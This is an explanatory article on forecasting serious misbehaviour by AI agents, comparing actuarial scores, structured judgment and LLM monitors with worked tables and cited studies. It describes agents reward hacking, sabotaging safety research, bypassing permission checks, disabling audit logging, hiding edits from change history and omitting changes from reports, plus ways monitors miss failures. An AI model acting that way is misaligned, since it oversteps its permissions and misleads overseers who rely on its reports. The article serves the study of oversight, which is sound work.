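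That last result suggests that cheating does not by itself make a model worse, and that the effect depends on whether the model learns to cheat as something forbidden or as something its instructions allow. Two transcripts could therefore show the same trick, yet one could be a much stronger sign of serious misbehaviour than the other. Asking the model about its attitude to cheating does not reliably tell them apart. Jose and Stastny trained some models on documents that presented cheating as acceptable, and those models said that it was, but after learning to cheat they were more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

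### The same model or the same session

These experiments compare models, so they don't test whether an agent that cheats is more likely to sabotage something later in the same session. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes reward hacking as a precursor to broader misalignment, but "precursor" here means a change in the model that comes with other changes.

Models that cheat more can also commit more sabotage, even if cheating and sabotage are unrelated within each model. Suppose model A cheats in half of its sessions and commits sabotage in 1%, while model B cheats in 1% of sessions and never commits sabotage. Suppose also that model A's sabotage is equally common in sessions with and without cheating.

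| Sessions | Number | With sabotage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cheated | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| Model A, did not cheat | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| Model B, cheated | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B, did not cheat | 99,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Both models, cheated | 51,000 | 500 | 0.98% |
| Both models, did not cheat | 149,000 | 500 | 0.34% |

An analyst who pooled the two models' sessions would find sabotage nearly three times as common in sessions with cheating as in sessions without it. But halting model A whenever it cheats would stop only half of the sabotage, the same share as halting half of its sessions at random. The frequent cheating is a good reason to investigate or withdraw model A, but not to single out particular sessions.

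UK AISI's sabotage continuation evaluation comes closer to testing escalation within a session. It gives a model a session in which the earlier reasoning and actions have already begun an attempt to sabotage safety research, then measures whether the model continues. This could show how dangerous a first step is once an agent has taken it. But the researchers supply the first step, so the test cannot show how often agents take it themselves, or whether a milder violation would also lead to sabotage.

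### What follow-up data would have to contain

To find out whether a minor violation warns of a serious one, a developer needs to count the sessions with and without the minor violation, and how many of each were followed by a serious one. Incident reports usually start from the serious cases, as the early studies of terrorists did. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached outside systems during testing, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A review like this gives the total number of runs, and if reviewers also recorded minor violations in all the runs that ended harmlessly, they could calculate a likelihood ratio.

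OpenAI's monitoring record offers little evidence on whether small violations warn of serious ones, because it contains about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. If each moderate alert came from a separate session and the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the chance of a serious escalation in such a session, compared with three in 10 million for all sessions. The record is therefore consistent with a moderate alert raising the risk a thousandfold or not at all.

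The number of sessions required is large but not impossible. Suppose a serious violation follows one in 1,000 minor violations and occurs in one in 10,000 other sessions, so the true ratio is 10. If a study finds *a* serious cases in the first group and *b* in the second, the 95% interval comes from multiplying and dividing the observed ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

With 20 serious cases in each group, this factor is about 1.9, so the interval is roughly 5 to 19. To observe that many cases, the developer would need 20,000 sessions with a minor violation and 200,000 without. If minor violations occurred in one session in 1,000, collecting the first group would take 20 million sessions.

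The two groups also have to be comparable. Longer sessions give an agent more time for both minor and serious violations, so the developer should compare sessions of similar length, with the same model version, tools and type of task. Reviewers should rate the early part of a transcript without seeing how it ended, to avoid the hindsight that may have inflated the results for TRAP-18. They should also record the apparent cause of each violation. Finally, they should record the time between the minor violation and the serious one, because a sign that appears two seconds before the damage is useful only if a monitor can halt the agent automatically.

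Halted sessions leave a gap in these data, which a developer could partly fill by continuing copies of them in a sandbox. For minor violations with little at stake, the developer could also let a random share of the real sessions continue under close supervision. That would be unsafe if the next step might be serious, so the developer would have only sandbox results for the most dangerous cases.

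## What would each approach look like for an AI agent?

An actuarial monitor for an AI agent would look up how often escalation followed similar scores. A structured-judgment monitor would have a person or an LLM rate a list of factors and then judge the risk. All weights and counts in the two example designs below are invented.

### The transcript

A user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in the part of a program that prints invoices. The test writes to a folder, and the agent gets a permission error. To allow access to the folder, the agent changes a setting in a configuration file that other teams also use, and the test then passes. In its summary, the agent tells the user that it corrected a date format and that the test now passes, but doesn't mention the configuration file. The user then sends the next task.

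Something similar has happened in practice. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version that found a way to edit files without permission, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. The agent in the invented example left its edit out of the summary but did not hide it from the change history.

Both monitors assess the session when the agent gives its summary. They forecast whether the agent will commit a serious violation, such as deleting data or breaking into another system, before the session ends.

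### Building the actuarial score

The developer first defines cues that different readers would count in the same way. "Changed something outside the task" is too vague, because readers could disagree about whether it covers the configuration edit, which the agent needed to make the test pass. A better rule might count any edit to a file that the user did not mention and that other teams use. A simple program can find permission errors, but checking a summary against the agent's actions probably requires an LLM. The LLM only records whether the cue is present, and a formula calculates the score.

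Next, the developer gathers past sessions and finds out how they ended. The cues must come from before the summary and the outcomes from after it. Otherwise, the same deletion could count as both the warning and the harm. Reviewers who decide whether a session escalated should not see its score. Suppose the developer has one million sessions, 100 of which escalated.

A cue gets more weight if it is much more common in sessions that escalated than in those that didn't. For example, agents might leave a change out of the summary in 32% of the sessions that escalated and 2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 16. If each point doubles the odds of escalation, this cue is worth four points, because 2⁴ is 16.

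| Cue | Sessions that escalated | Other sessions | Points on its own | Points in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met a permission error or similar block | 40% | 10% | +2 | +1 |
| Got past the block another way | 24% | 3% | +3 | +2 |
| Changed something outside the task | 24% | 3% | +3 | +2 |
| Left a change out of the summary | 32% | 2% | +4 | +3 |
| Used a password it was not given for the task | 16% | 0.5% | +5 | +4 |
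| Asked the user before continuing | 5% | 10% | −1 | −1 |

The final weights are smaller because the cues overlap. An agent can't get past a block without meeting one, so adding the full points for both would count some of the same evidence twice. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, avoids this by estimating all the weights together:

log₂(odds of escalation) = constant + points for the cues present

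The invented agent showed the first four cues, so its score is 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8. Adding the points each cue gets when scored separately would have given 12, which would make the odds 16 times as high.

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten outcomes for each fitted weight, so the 100 escalations are enough for six cues but not for 30.

The developer then tests the score on another million sessions from a later period, because the first set would make it look too accurate. The results from the new sessions become the published table:

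| Score | Sessions | Escalated later | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 900,000 | 40 | 0.004% |
| 1 to 3 | 80,000 | 12 | 0.015% |
| 4 to 6 | 18,000 | 18 | 0.1% |
| 7 to 9 | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| 10 or more | 200 | 12 | 6% |

The agent's score of 8 corresponds to a 1% chance of escalation, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.6%. That is 100 times the base rate, but 99 out of 100 such sessions would still end without a serious violation. In the table, 40 of the 100 escalations came from sessions that scored zero or less, so the cues gave no warning of them.

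The last step is to refit the score as agents and their tasks change, because its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the example of a safety classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. No one can detect the fall until someone supplies the correct labels, which may take days or weeks. The paper proposes an alarm that goes off when the pattern of scores changes. Such an alarm could alert a developer to a change in traffic, but it could not show whether the score had become less accurate.

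### Building the structured assessment

Structured judgment may also suit subjects that nobody can interview. Hogue, Howell and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, propose using it to assess the risk that a dog will bite someone. In Britain, experts who assess dogs for the courts need no training in risk assessment. Some provoke the dog, for instance by taking away its food with an artificial hand, and assume it would react the same way elsewhere. Tests in animal shelters have poorly predicted how dogs behave in a home. One study looked at 37 factors that rehoming staff considered important and found evidence linking only four to human safety.

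Hogue and colleagues would start by defining the behaviour as biting a person, which excludes growling and lunging. They would then review the evidence on risk factors, combine it into one list and define each factor so that an assessor can decide whether it applies fully, partly or not at all. The factors would cover the owner and the home as well as the dog. The tool is still only a plan, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work.

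They want to predict how likely a dog is to bite, not how severe the bite would be, because severity depends partly on the dog's size. The same choice would suit AI agents, since the harm an agent can do depends partly on its access to files and systems. An assessor should therefore judge separately how likely the agent is to break a rule and how much damage it could do.

A developer could use the same steps to write a list of factors for coding agents. An assessor might rate the invented transcript like this:

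| Factor | Rating | Evidence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around a block | Present | Changed an access setting after a permission error | High |
| Acting outside the task | Present | Edited a configuration file that other teams use | High |
| Misleading the user | Partly present | Left the edit out of the summary but not out of the change history | High |
| Knowing that the act was forbidden | Don't know | Wrote no reasoning between the error and the edit | High |
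| Access to valuable systems | Partly present | Can change shared settings but cannot read customer data | Moderate |
| Pressure to finish | Absent | The user set no deadline | Low |

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the values agents display, has useful rules for such ratings. Raters use only observable behaviour, do not infer hidden intent and record the evidence for every score. Under these rules, the assessor in the table can't infer from the edit alone that the agent knew it was forbidden. Raters also give the lowest score they can defend when the evidence is ambiguous. This rule would be risky for a monitor, because on a list of warning signs it would make unclear cases look safe.

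A "don't know" option avoids that problem, but a developer who adds up the ratings still has to decide how to count it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that lets LLM judges mark criteria they cannot assess. The user can skip those criteria or count them as zero, among other choices. If "present" scores two points and "partly present" scores one, the invented transcript scores six. That is 60% of the maximum if the developer skips the unknown factor and 50% if the developer counts it as zero. If the factor turned out to be present, the figure would be 67%. An assessor using structured judgment does not need a total.

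The assessor next writes a formulation. The agent may have treated the permission error as a fault to repair and reported only what the user had asked about. If so, the danger is greatest when a safeguard blocks the agent from finishing a task. Alternatively, the agent may have left the edit out of its report because it knew the edit was forbidden. The assessor should note both explanations and a way to test them, such as asking the agent to list every file it changed. If the agent omits or denies the edit, that would support the second explanation, but an honest answer would not rule it out.

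After investigating Mythos Preview, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, without a hidden goal of its own. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5.1, which in rare cases worked around broken permission checks or overstated what the user had authorised. These findings make the first explanation more plausible for similar models. But Anthropic also found signs in the internal activations of early Mythos Preview versions that they were aware of deceiving someone during cover-ups, so a model can be trying to finish a task and still knowingly hide a violation.

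The assessor also writes scenarios. In one, the agent is blocked again two tasks later, this time on the live payment system, and gives itself access to customer records. In another, the agent does nothing else wrong, but an intruder uses the folder it opened. The actuarial score doesn't cover the second scenario, because it predicts only later violations by the agent.

The assessor might give a final rating of "moderate" because the agent changed a safeguard without reporting it, but the change is easy to undo and still appears in the history. The assessor would raise the rating to "high" if the agent denied the edit. The plan could be to restore the setting, question the agent and check whether other sessions changed the same file.

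If the agent had hidden the edit from the change history, as the early version of Mythos Preview did, the assessor could take this into account immediately. The actuarial score would still be 8, because hiding a change from the history isn't one of its cues. Adding this cue would be difficult, because Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. A million sessions would probably contain too few to estimate a weight.

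### Where existing monitors fit

Most automatic monitors are not actuarial, even when they produce a number.

| Monitor | How it reaches a verdict | Closest method |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Formula fitted to labelled cases | Actuarial score, if someone publishes the outcome rate for each score |
| Guard model | Classifier trained on examples of harmful text | Statistical rule for detection |
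| Plain LLM judge | Overall impression | Unstructured judgment |
| LLM judge with a rubric and fixed weights | Sum of ratings | Mechanical rule |
| LLM judge with a rubric and its own final rating | Judgment after rating each factor | Structured judgment |

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained an activation probe to forecast whether a model would comply with a harmful request. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each sentence of its reasoning and compressed them to 50 numbers. They then used logistic regression to fit weights for these numbers, based on cases in which an automatic evaluator had judged the final answer safe or unsafe. The probe could make useful forecasts before the model had finished reasoning.

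This is close to an actuarial score because the weights come from what happened next. But up to 75% of the examples were unsafe, and the researchers gave extra weight to the less common outcome, so the probe's probabilities would not match the rates in ordinary use. A developer would have to count outcomes in ordinary use before relying on them. The 50 numbers are also hard to interpret, so a reviewer can't easily tell whether the probe relies on a coincidence in the training data.

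Guard models are safety filters such as Qwen3Guard, which *PreAct-Bench* tested. Their training labels describe the text itself, not what happened after it, so they are built for detection rather than forecasting.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses ordinary LLM judges. The judge reads the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the results, but not the agent's reasoning. It writes an explanation and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If it refuses or gives no valid score, the researchers record a 5, so a 5 can mean either moderate suspicion or a missing or invalid score.

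Nobody has counted how often escalation follows a suspicion score of 7, so the score can't be read as a 70% chance of escalation, or as any other probability. This means the judge is not actuarial, even if it gives the same transcript a 7 every time and so counts as a mechanical rule. Its impressions may reflect past cases in the text it learned from, but, like an experienced clinician's, they come without a record of how often each was right. Without a fixed list of factors, the judge may also consider different facts in different transcripts, as a clinician using unstructured judgment can.

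A developer can turn the judge's ratings into an actuarial score by recording outcomes. If 25 of 5,000 past sessions rated 7 escalated, a rating of 7 corresponds to an escalation rate of 0.5%. The developer would have to count again after changing the judge's prompt or the model behind it.

How to classify an LLM judge with a rubric depends on how the final rating is produced. Rao and Callison-Burch's software has the judge rate each criterion in a separate request, so that its impression of one is less likely to affect its rating of another. The software then combines the ratings by a mechanical rule, with weights based on the rubric designer's opinion. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of agents' actions, similarly combines weighted scores on several dimensions into one number. To resemble structured judgment, the judge would need to consider how the ratings fit together,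 write a formulation and scenarios, and choose the final rating itself.

Rao and Callison-Burch also require an explanation for every verdict. This helps reviewers find mistakes, but they warn that an LLM may produce the explanation after the fact, so it may not show how the judge reached its verdict.

A formula can also have weights fitted to data without being actuarial. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer nine questions about conversations with an AI assistant, then trained a small neural network to predict from the answers how each of 24 human judges would rate the conversation. Like Goldberg's equations for clinicians, the network modelled how the judges make their ratings. A monitor built this way would predict how worried a reviewer would be rather than the chance of escalation, though its predictions could be useful for sorting transcripts.

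### Where the comparison with people fails

Developers can test what causes an agent's behaviour by rerunning a session with one detail changed. A psychologist who thinks that drinking causes a man's violence has no comparable test. Suppose a developer restarts the invented session 500 times from just before the permission error, and removes the error in half of the runs. If the agent edits the configuration file in 60 of the 250 runs with the error and 2 of the 250 without it, the error is clearly a cause of the edit. This would support the assessor's high relevance rating for getting around a block.

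Replays can still miss the worst behaviour. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours, partly by replaying a week of real prompts from its internal coding agents. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic says the tests did not pressure the model enough in very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to show up in a small number of transcripts.

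Many copies of the same model can run at once, so a developer who finds a fault in one session can search for it in thousands of others. But those sessions provide less varied evidence than the same number of people would. Even a million sessions covering many tasks would be evidence about only one model, whereas the VRAG was based on 618 different men.

Copies of an LLM judge also share its errors. *Agent-ValueBench* compared an LLM judge with three psychologists on 1,080 items, each rated from 0 to 2. The judge's ratings matched the psychologists' exactly on 91.8% of items. When they differed, the judge most often gave a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1. Ten copies of that judge would probably repeat this mistake, which ten different people might not all make.

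Developers can also create test cases, such as the paired sequences in *PreAct-Bench*, whereas nobody could ethically arrange such pairs of violent patients. Created cases are especially useful because serious real outcomes are scarce. Anthropic observed only a few dozen significant incidents during its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, but many came from staff deliberately testing the system.

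But made-to-order cases are a poor basis for weights. If the writers make half of their bad agents hide their edits, a formula fitted to those cases will be weighted as if half of all bad agents do so. A developer could use these cases to test whether a monitor detects an omission, but needs real sessions to set the weight for it.

The reasoning that a monitor reads may also become less informative. Taylor and colleagues report that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Anthropic found a few training episodes in which internal signals suggested that Mythos Preview was considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning did not mention this. Psychologists also encounter misleading self-reports, but they do not expect patients in general to become harder to read every few months.

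After this change, if the actuarial score had a cue for written plans to break a rule, scores would fall because the cue would appear less often, even if the agents behaved no better. The structured assessor would record more "don't know" ratings, which would at least make the loss of reasoning visible. Some measurements may still work without the reasoning. Williams and colleagues used replayed public conversations to forecast how often models would misbehave. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

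### Which past cases should count

A rate based on past cases depends on which cases the developer considers similar. This is called the reference-class problem. The invented agent's 1% risk comes from all 1,800 sessions with scores from 7 to 9, but the developer could choose a narrower group.

| Past sessions with scores from 7 to 9 | Number | Escalated | Rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All model versions | 1,800 | 18 | 1% (0.6% to 1.6%) |
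| All versions, with an edit to shared configuration | 40 | 4 | 10% (4% to 23%) |
| Current version only | 60 | 0 | 0% (up to 5%) |
| Current version, with an edit to shared configuration | 2 | 0 | 0% (up to 78%) |

The last group is most like the new case, but it has only two sessions, which is almost no evidence. The first group has the most evidence, but it mixes different models and kinds of edit. The 10% rate may reflect a real danger in changing shared settings, or the developer may have noticed that group only because four of its sessions went badly. The data alone do not determine which group to use.

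Psychologists face the same problem when they choose between the two tables for Static-99R. The problem is worse for AI agents because the most relevant group is empty when a model is new. The previous model's record may be a poor substitute. In Anthropic's propensity tests, Mythos Preview seemed less risky than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the risk from Mythos Preview mainly to its greater capabilities and the new uses they allow, which the older model's record would not cover.

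Developers may not know that the model has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how GPT-4o became unusually agreeable in April 2025 under the same name. Researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from it. On the fixed set, the developer measures how often the outcome changes between versions, which can reveal changes that an overall rate would hide. Suppose the old and new versions of an agent each make unauthorised edits in 30 of 1,000 test sessions, but only ten of those sessions are common to both. The rate is 3% for both versions, yet the outcome has changed in 40 sessions, or 4%. Agents can behave differently from one run to the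 next, so the developer should compare this figure with how often the outcome changes between two runs of the same version.

Replaying old sessions with the new model can help fill the empty group, but the results still depend on how closely the old sessions resemble the new ones. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44.

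Structured judgment has the same problem, because an assessor who rates the invented agent as a moderate risk is also comparing it with other agents, but may not say which ones. The developer could ask the assessor to name the comparison group in the written reasons, so that a second assessor can see whether the two disagree about the agent or about which past cases are relevant.

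## Which approach has done better in tests on AI systems?

Neither mechanical rules nor LLM judges have done better in every test on AI systems. A computed rule beat LLM monitors in one study, and an LLM judge beat fixed patterns in another. Neither study included an actuarial score or full structured judgment, so both are only indirect evidence in the older debate over whether formulas predict better than experts.

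### A computed rule against LLM monitors

Several messages that each look harmless can together lead an AI agent to break a policy. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, simulated this with agents that all ran on the language model Llama-3.3-70B and exchanged messages during two tasks. In a software task, the policy required audit logging to stay on, but agents switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. In the other task, agents could approve requests only after a verification desk had confirmed them, and none of the 1,800 decisions broke this policy.

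A computed rule and several LLM monitors scored each decision before the agent acted. The LLMs read the policy and everything the agent had read. Chidichimo let each monitor flag its highest-scoring decisions, up to a limit of 503, which was the true number of violations.

| Monitor | AUC | Flags that were right | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed rule | 0.90 | 98% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.96 | 72% | 72% |
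| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 0.96 | 74% | 74% |

The computed rule starts with the probability that the agent will take the forbidden action. Chidichimo calculated this by running the agent's own model on the same messages. A filter then removes decisions in which a single message does most of the work. It uses a measure called support:

support = log₂(probability of the forbidden action / probability of the alternative)

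Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 4 count as 4. A support of 4 means that the forbidden action is at least 16 times as likely as the alternative. Rerunning the model with some messages removed gives three quantities:

- total added support: how much all the messages together raise support
- necessity: how much support falls when one message is missing
- sufficiency: how much one message raises support on its own.

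For each message, the filter takes the smaller of necessity and sufficiency and divides it by the total added support. It keeps a decision only if the messages add some support and no message has a result above 0.5. Suppose support is 0 without any messages and 4 with all of them:

| What leads to the action | Necessity of a key message | Sufficiency of a key message | Result | Does the filter keep the decision? |
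|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message is enough | 4 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Two messages make the same point | 0 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Two messages work only together | 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The rule is therefore built for violations that depend on several messages. In 18 of the 503 violations, the messages added no support, and Chidichimo traced another 83 to a single message. These 101 cases are 20% of the violations, about the same share as the rule missed.

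Those misses also explain why the rule has a lower AUC even though a larger share of its flags are right. If every decision that the filter removes gets the same lowest score, a missed violation ties with almost every harmless decision, while the other 80% of violations rank above almost every harmless decision. Ties count as half, so the AUC is about 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90. GPT-6 Astra correctly ranks more pairs of a violation and a harmless decision, but about 141 of its 503 flags (28%) are harmless decisions. Those are only 4% of all harmless decisions, too few to lower its AUC much.

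The rule had an advantage over the LLM monitors because it used Llama's own probabilities, while they had to predict how Llama would react to the messages. In the logging task, 96% of the rule's flags were right even without a filter. The figure fell to 34% when Chidichimo added the approval task, probably because agents often had good reason to approve a request. The filter solved this problem, but with two other filters that Chidichimo tried on the same decisions, only 72% and 73% of flags were right, no better than the LLM monitors. The rule's success may therefore depend on a filter that happens to suit these two tasks.

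A separate experiment shows what each kind of monitor does well. Chidichimo wrote conversations whose messages gave evidence of a violation, and decoys in which mismatched names broke the connection between the facts. The table gives the AUC for two questions about these conversations.

| Question | Llama's own probability | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the messages support a violation? | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
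| Will the agent commit the violation? | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The LLM monitors interpreted the policy and the facts much more accurately, but they could not predict which conversations would sway Llama. The agent's own probabilities are useful for forecasting its next act if someone has already specified which act is forbidden and has access to the model's weights.

A developer also has to set the threshold without knowing how many violations will occur. Chidichimo tested this by choosing thresholds on episodes with neutral instructions and applying them to episodes in which the agents were under pressure or had an incentive to break the policy. The rule caught 81% of violations, and 99% of its flags were right. Gemini caught 66%, and 81% of its flags were right. All of GPT-6 Astra's flags were right, but it caught only 1% of violations because its threshold was far too high. That threshold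 was very unstable, and the 95% interval for the share of violations caught ran from 1% to 72%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to assess 649 of the 4,200 decisions, so a developer using it would also need a policy for refusals.

### An LLM judge against fixed patterns

Simple rules did much worse in a test of monitors for coding agents. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) had language models write 108 runs in which an agent goes rogue, for example by copying secret data or giving itself extra permissions. Each was paired with a clean run of the same task. The monitors saw one step at a time and had to flag a rogue action before the agent carried it out.

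The last two columns of the table use Bayes' rule to estimate what fraction of flags would be correct at lower base rates. The 8.1% rate is the share of rogue runs in a larger collection that Felicia and colleagues assembled, not a rate observed in real use.

| Monitor | Rogue runs caught | False-alarm rate | Flags right at 8.1% | Flags right at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86% | 78% | 9% | 1% |
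| 23 types of fixed constraint | 24% | 25% | 8% | 1% |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 15% |
| Patterns first, LLM judge if unclear | 76% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| LLM judge (o4-mini) | 88% | 0.9% | 90% | 50% |

The calculation for GPT-4.1-mini at a base rate of 1% is

0.954 × 0.01 / (0.954 × 0.01 + 0.056 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

This figure is imprecise because it depends on six false alarms in 108 clean runs. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 2.6% to 11.6%, so the share of correct flags could be from 8% to 27%. The figure for o4-mini depends on a single false alarm.

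The patterns also flagged runs at the wrong time. On average, their first flag came five steps before the rogue action. These early flags were reactions to ordinary code rather than useful warnings, as the patterns also flagged 78% of the clean runs. Of the rogue runs they caught, they flagged only 23% at the rogue step or within the next three, about the same as flagging a random step. For GPT-4.1-mini the figure was 89%, most often at the rogue step itself.

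The combined system of patterns and judge was less accurate than the judge alone. The patterns decided about 74% of steps without the judge, which saved money but meant the judge could not correct the patterns' confident mistakes.

The result is less secure than the table suggests, because the ranking on false alarms reversed on a larger set of 1,278 runs, where the patterns wrongly flagged 19% of clean runs and the judge 36%. Felicia and colleagues note that they developed the patterns on the same templates as these runs, which favoured the patterns. They also suggest that the clean runs were unusually hard for the judge, but it is less clear why its false-alarm rate was more than six times higher than on the smaller set. The judge caught only 62% of rogue runs in the larger set, and if 1% of runs were rogue, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

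Felicia and colleagues' patterns came from security guidelines, and nobody had fitted them to past outcomes. The test is good evidence against using such patterns alone, but it does not show how an actuarial score would have done.

### Scores on new models and new kinds of failure

Fitted scores can be very accurate in conditions like those they were fitted on and fail completely in others. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a fitted score for detecting when narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely. The score assesses saved copies of a model during training, not sessions with users.

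Nghiem and colleagues measured how far each copy's internal activations had moved along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. They used formulas to predict the share of misaligned answers from these measurements, and counted a copy as dangerous if the actual share exceeded 6%. On four models and three new training datasets, the best formula missed 1.8% of dangerous copies and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones.

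The same formulas did much worse on Qwen 14B, a larger model from outside the original four:

| Formula | Dangerous copies missed, original models | Dangerous copies missed, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (combines many decision trees) | 1.8% | 100% |
| Gradient boosting (adds trees that correct earlier errors) | 2.3% | 94.5% |
| Ridge regression (weighted sum) | 16.6% | 34.5% |

The random forest was the most accurate formula on the original models, but it missed every dangerous copy of Qwen 14B. After the researchers refitted it on Qwen 14B's own training runs, it missed 16.4%. The simpler weighted sum held up better, which fits Grove and Meehl's advice to prefer simple scores when moving to a new clinic, but it had wrongly flagged 21% of safe copies of the original models. The move to another new model, Phi-4, went well without refitting, but a developer can't know whether a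 formula will work on a new model without testing it there.

The score's ranking held up better than its threshold under some changes. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the score still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed about 22% of dangerous copies. Similarly, risk scores for released prisoners often rank people well in places where the rates they predict are wrong.

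Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether monitors catch unfamiliar kinds of failure. Commercial monitors may already have been trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own classifier on data that left out seven kinds. They set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar, harmless conversations.

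The study compared the classifier with an instruction-following model that scored conversations against written principles. It also added two measures of unfamiliarity to the classifier: how low a probability a model trained on safe conversations assigns to the text, and how unusual its internal activations are.

| Type of failure | Caught by classifier | Caught by classifier with unfamiliarity scores | Caught by prompted model |
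|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 91% | 91% | 50% |
| Jailbreaks (tricks to get around safety training) | 46% | 70% | 33% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Hiding tool use | 3% | 2% | 15% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Scheming | 37% | 51% | 11% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Trying to control the user | 83% | 90% | 14% |

The published averages are 38.8%, 45.7% and 18.2%, but they include the familiar failures. The averages for the seven unfamiliar kinds alone are about 31%, 39% and 14%. The prompted model did worse overall, although it caught more cases of hidden tool use. It was a version of Gemma 2 9B without safety training, so its results are weak evidence of how the stronger LLM judges available now would perform.

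The unfamiliarity scores work somewhat like a "don't know" rating, because they make a lack of experience a reason for caution. They also flag harmless things that are new. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but the version with both unfamiliarity scores flagged 98%. Giving the activation measure 20 Swahili examples reduced the false-alarm rate of the classifier with that measure from 98% to 8%. A developer can therefore correct this kind of mistake with a few examples, but only after reviewers have noticed it.

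Training an LLM judge can cause a similar problem. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. The share of insecure code it missed fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But the trained model missed 86% of coding cases in which an AI model exploited a loophole in its task. Even a version trained on all the researchers' data missed 70% of one kind of loophole case, up from 49% before training.

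### Do rubrics help LLM judges?

A rubric can make an LLM judge more accurate, but it can also make the judge flag too much. On their larger set of runs, Felicia and colleagues compared a bare question, "Is this step safe?", with a prompt that listed types of violation and gave examples. The more detailed prompt raised the share of rogue runs caught from 52% to 62% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 44% to 36%. Asking the judge to reason before answering improved the results only slightly further.

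Yang and colleagues instead tested whether judges do better when they have to give evidence. Their benchmark has 3,010 cases, half of which involve misbehaviour. Under one prompt the judge had to give only a verdict, while under the other it also had to name each problem, rate its severity and quote the evidence. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is higher when a flag is more informative.

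| Judge | Bad cases missed, without → with evidence | False-alarm rate, without → with evidence | Likelihood ratio, without → with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% → 25% | 32% → 50% | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 13% | 41% → 53% | 2.0 → 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% → 7% | 36% → 58% | 2.4 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 20% | 39% → 36% | 1.8 → 2.2 |

All four judges missed fewer bad cases when they had to give evidence, but for three of them each flag became less informative. This happened even though the prompt told them to be conservative and report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. A judge that has to look for quotable evidence may find something suspicious in almost any transcript. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may handle the instruction better.

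Structured assessment also requires the judge to rate each factor correctly. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this step on 2,458 cases, each pairing an AI output with one requirement, such as not revealing hidden instructions. Most of the requirements concern the quality of the work, not misbehaviour. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy when the requirement is met and its accuracy when it isn't. On transcripts of coding agents, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, close to the human annotators' 90.5%.

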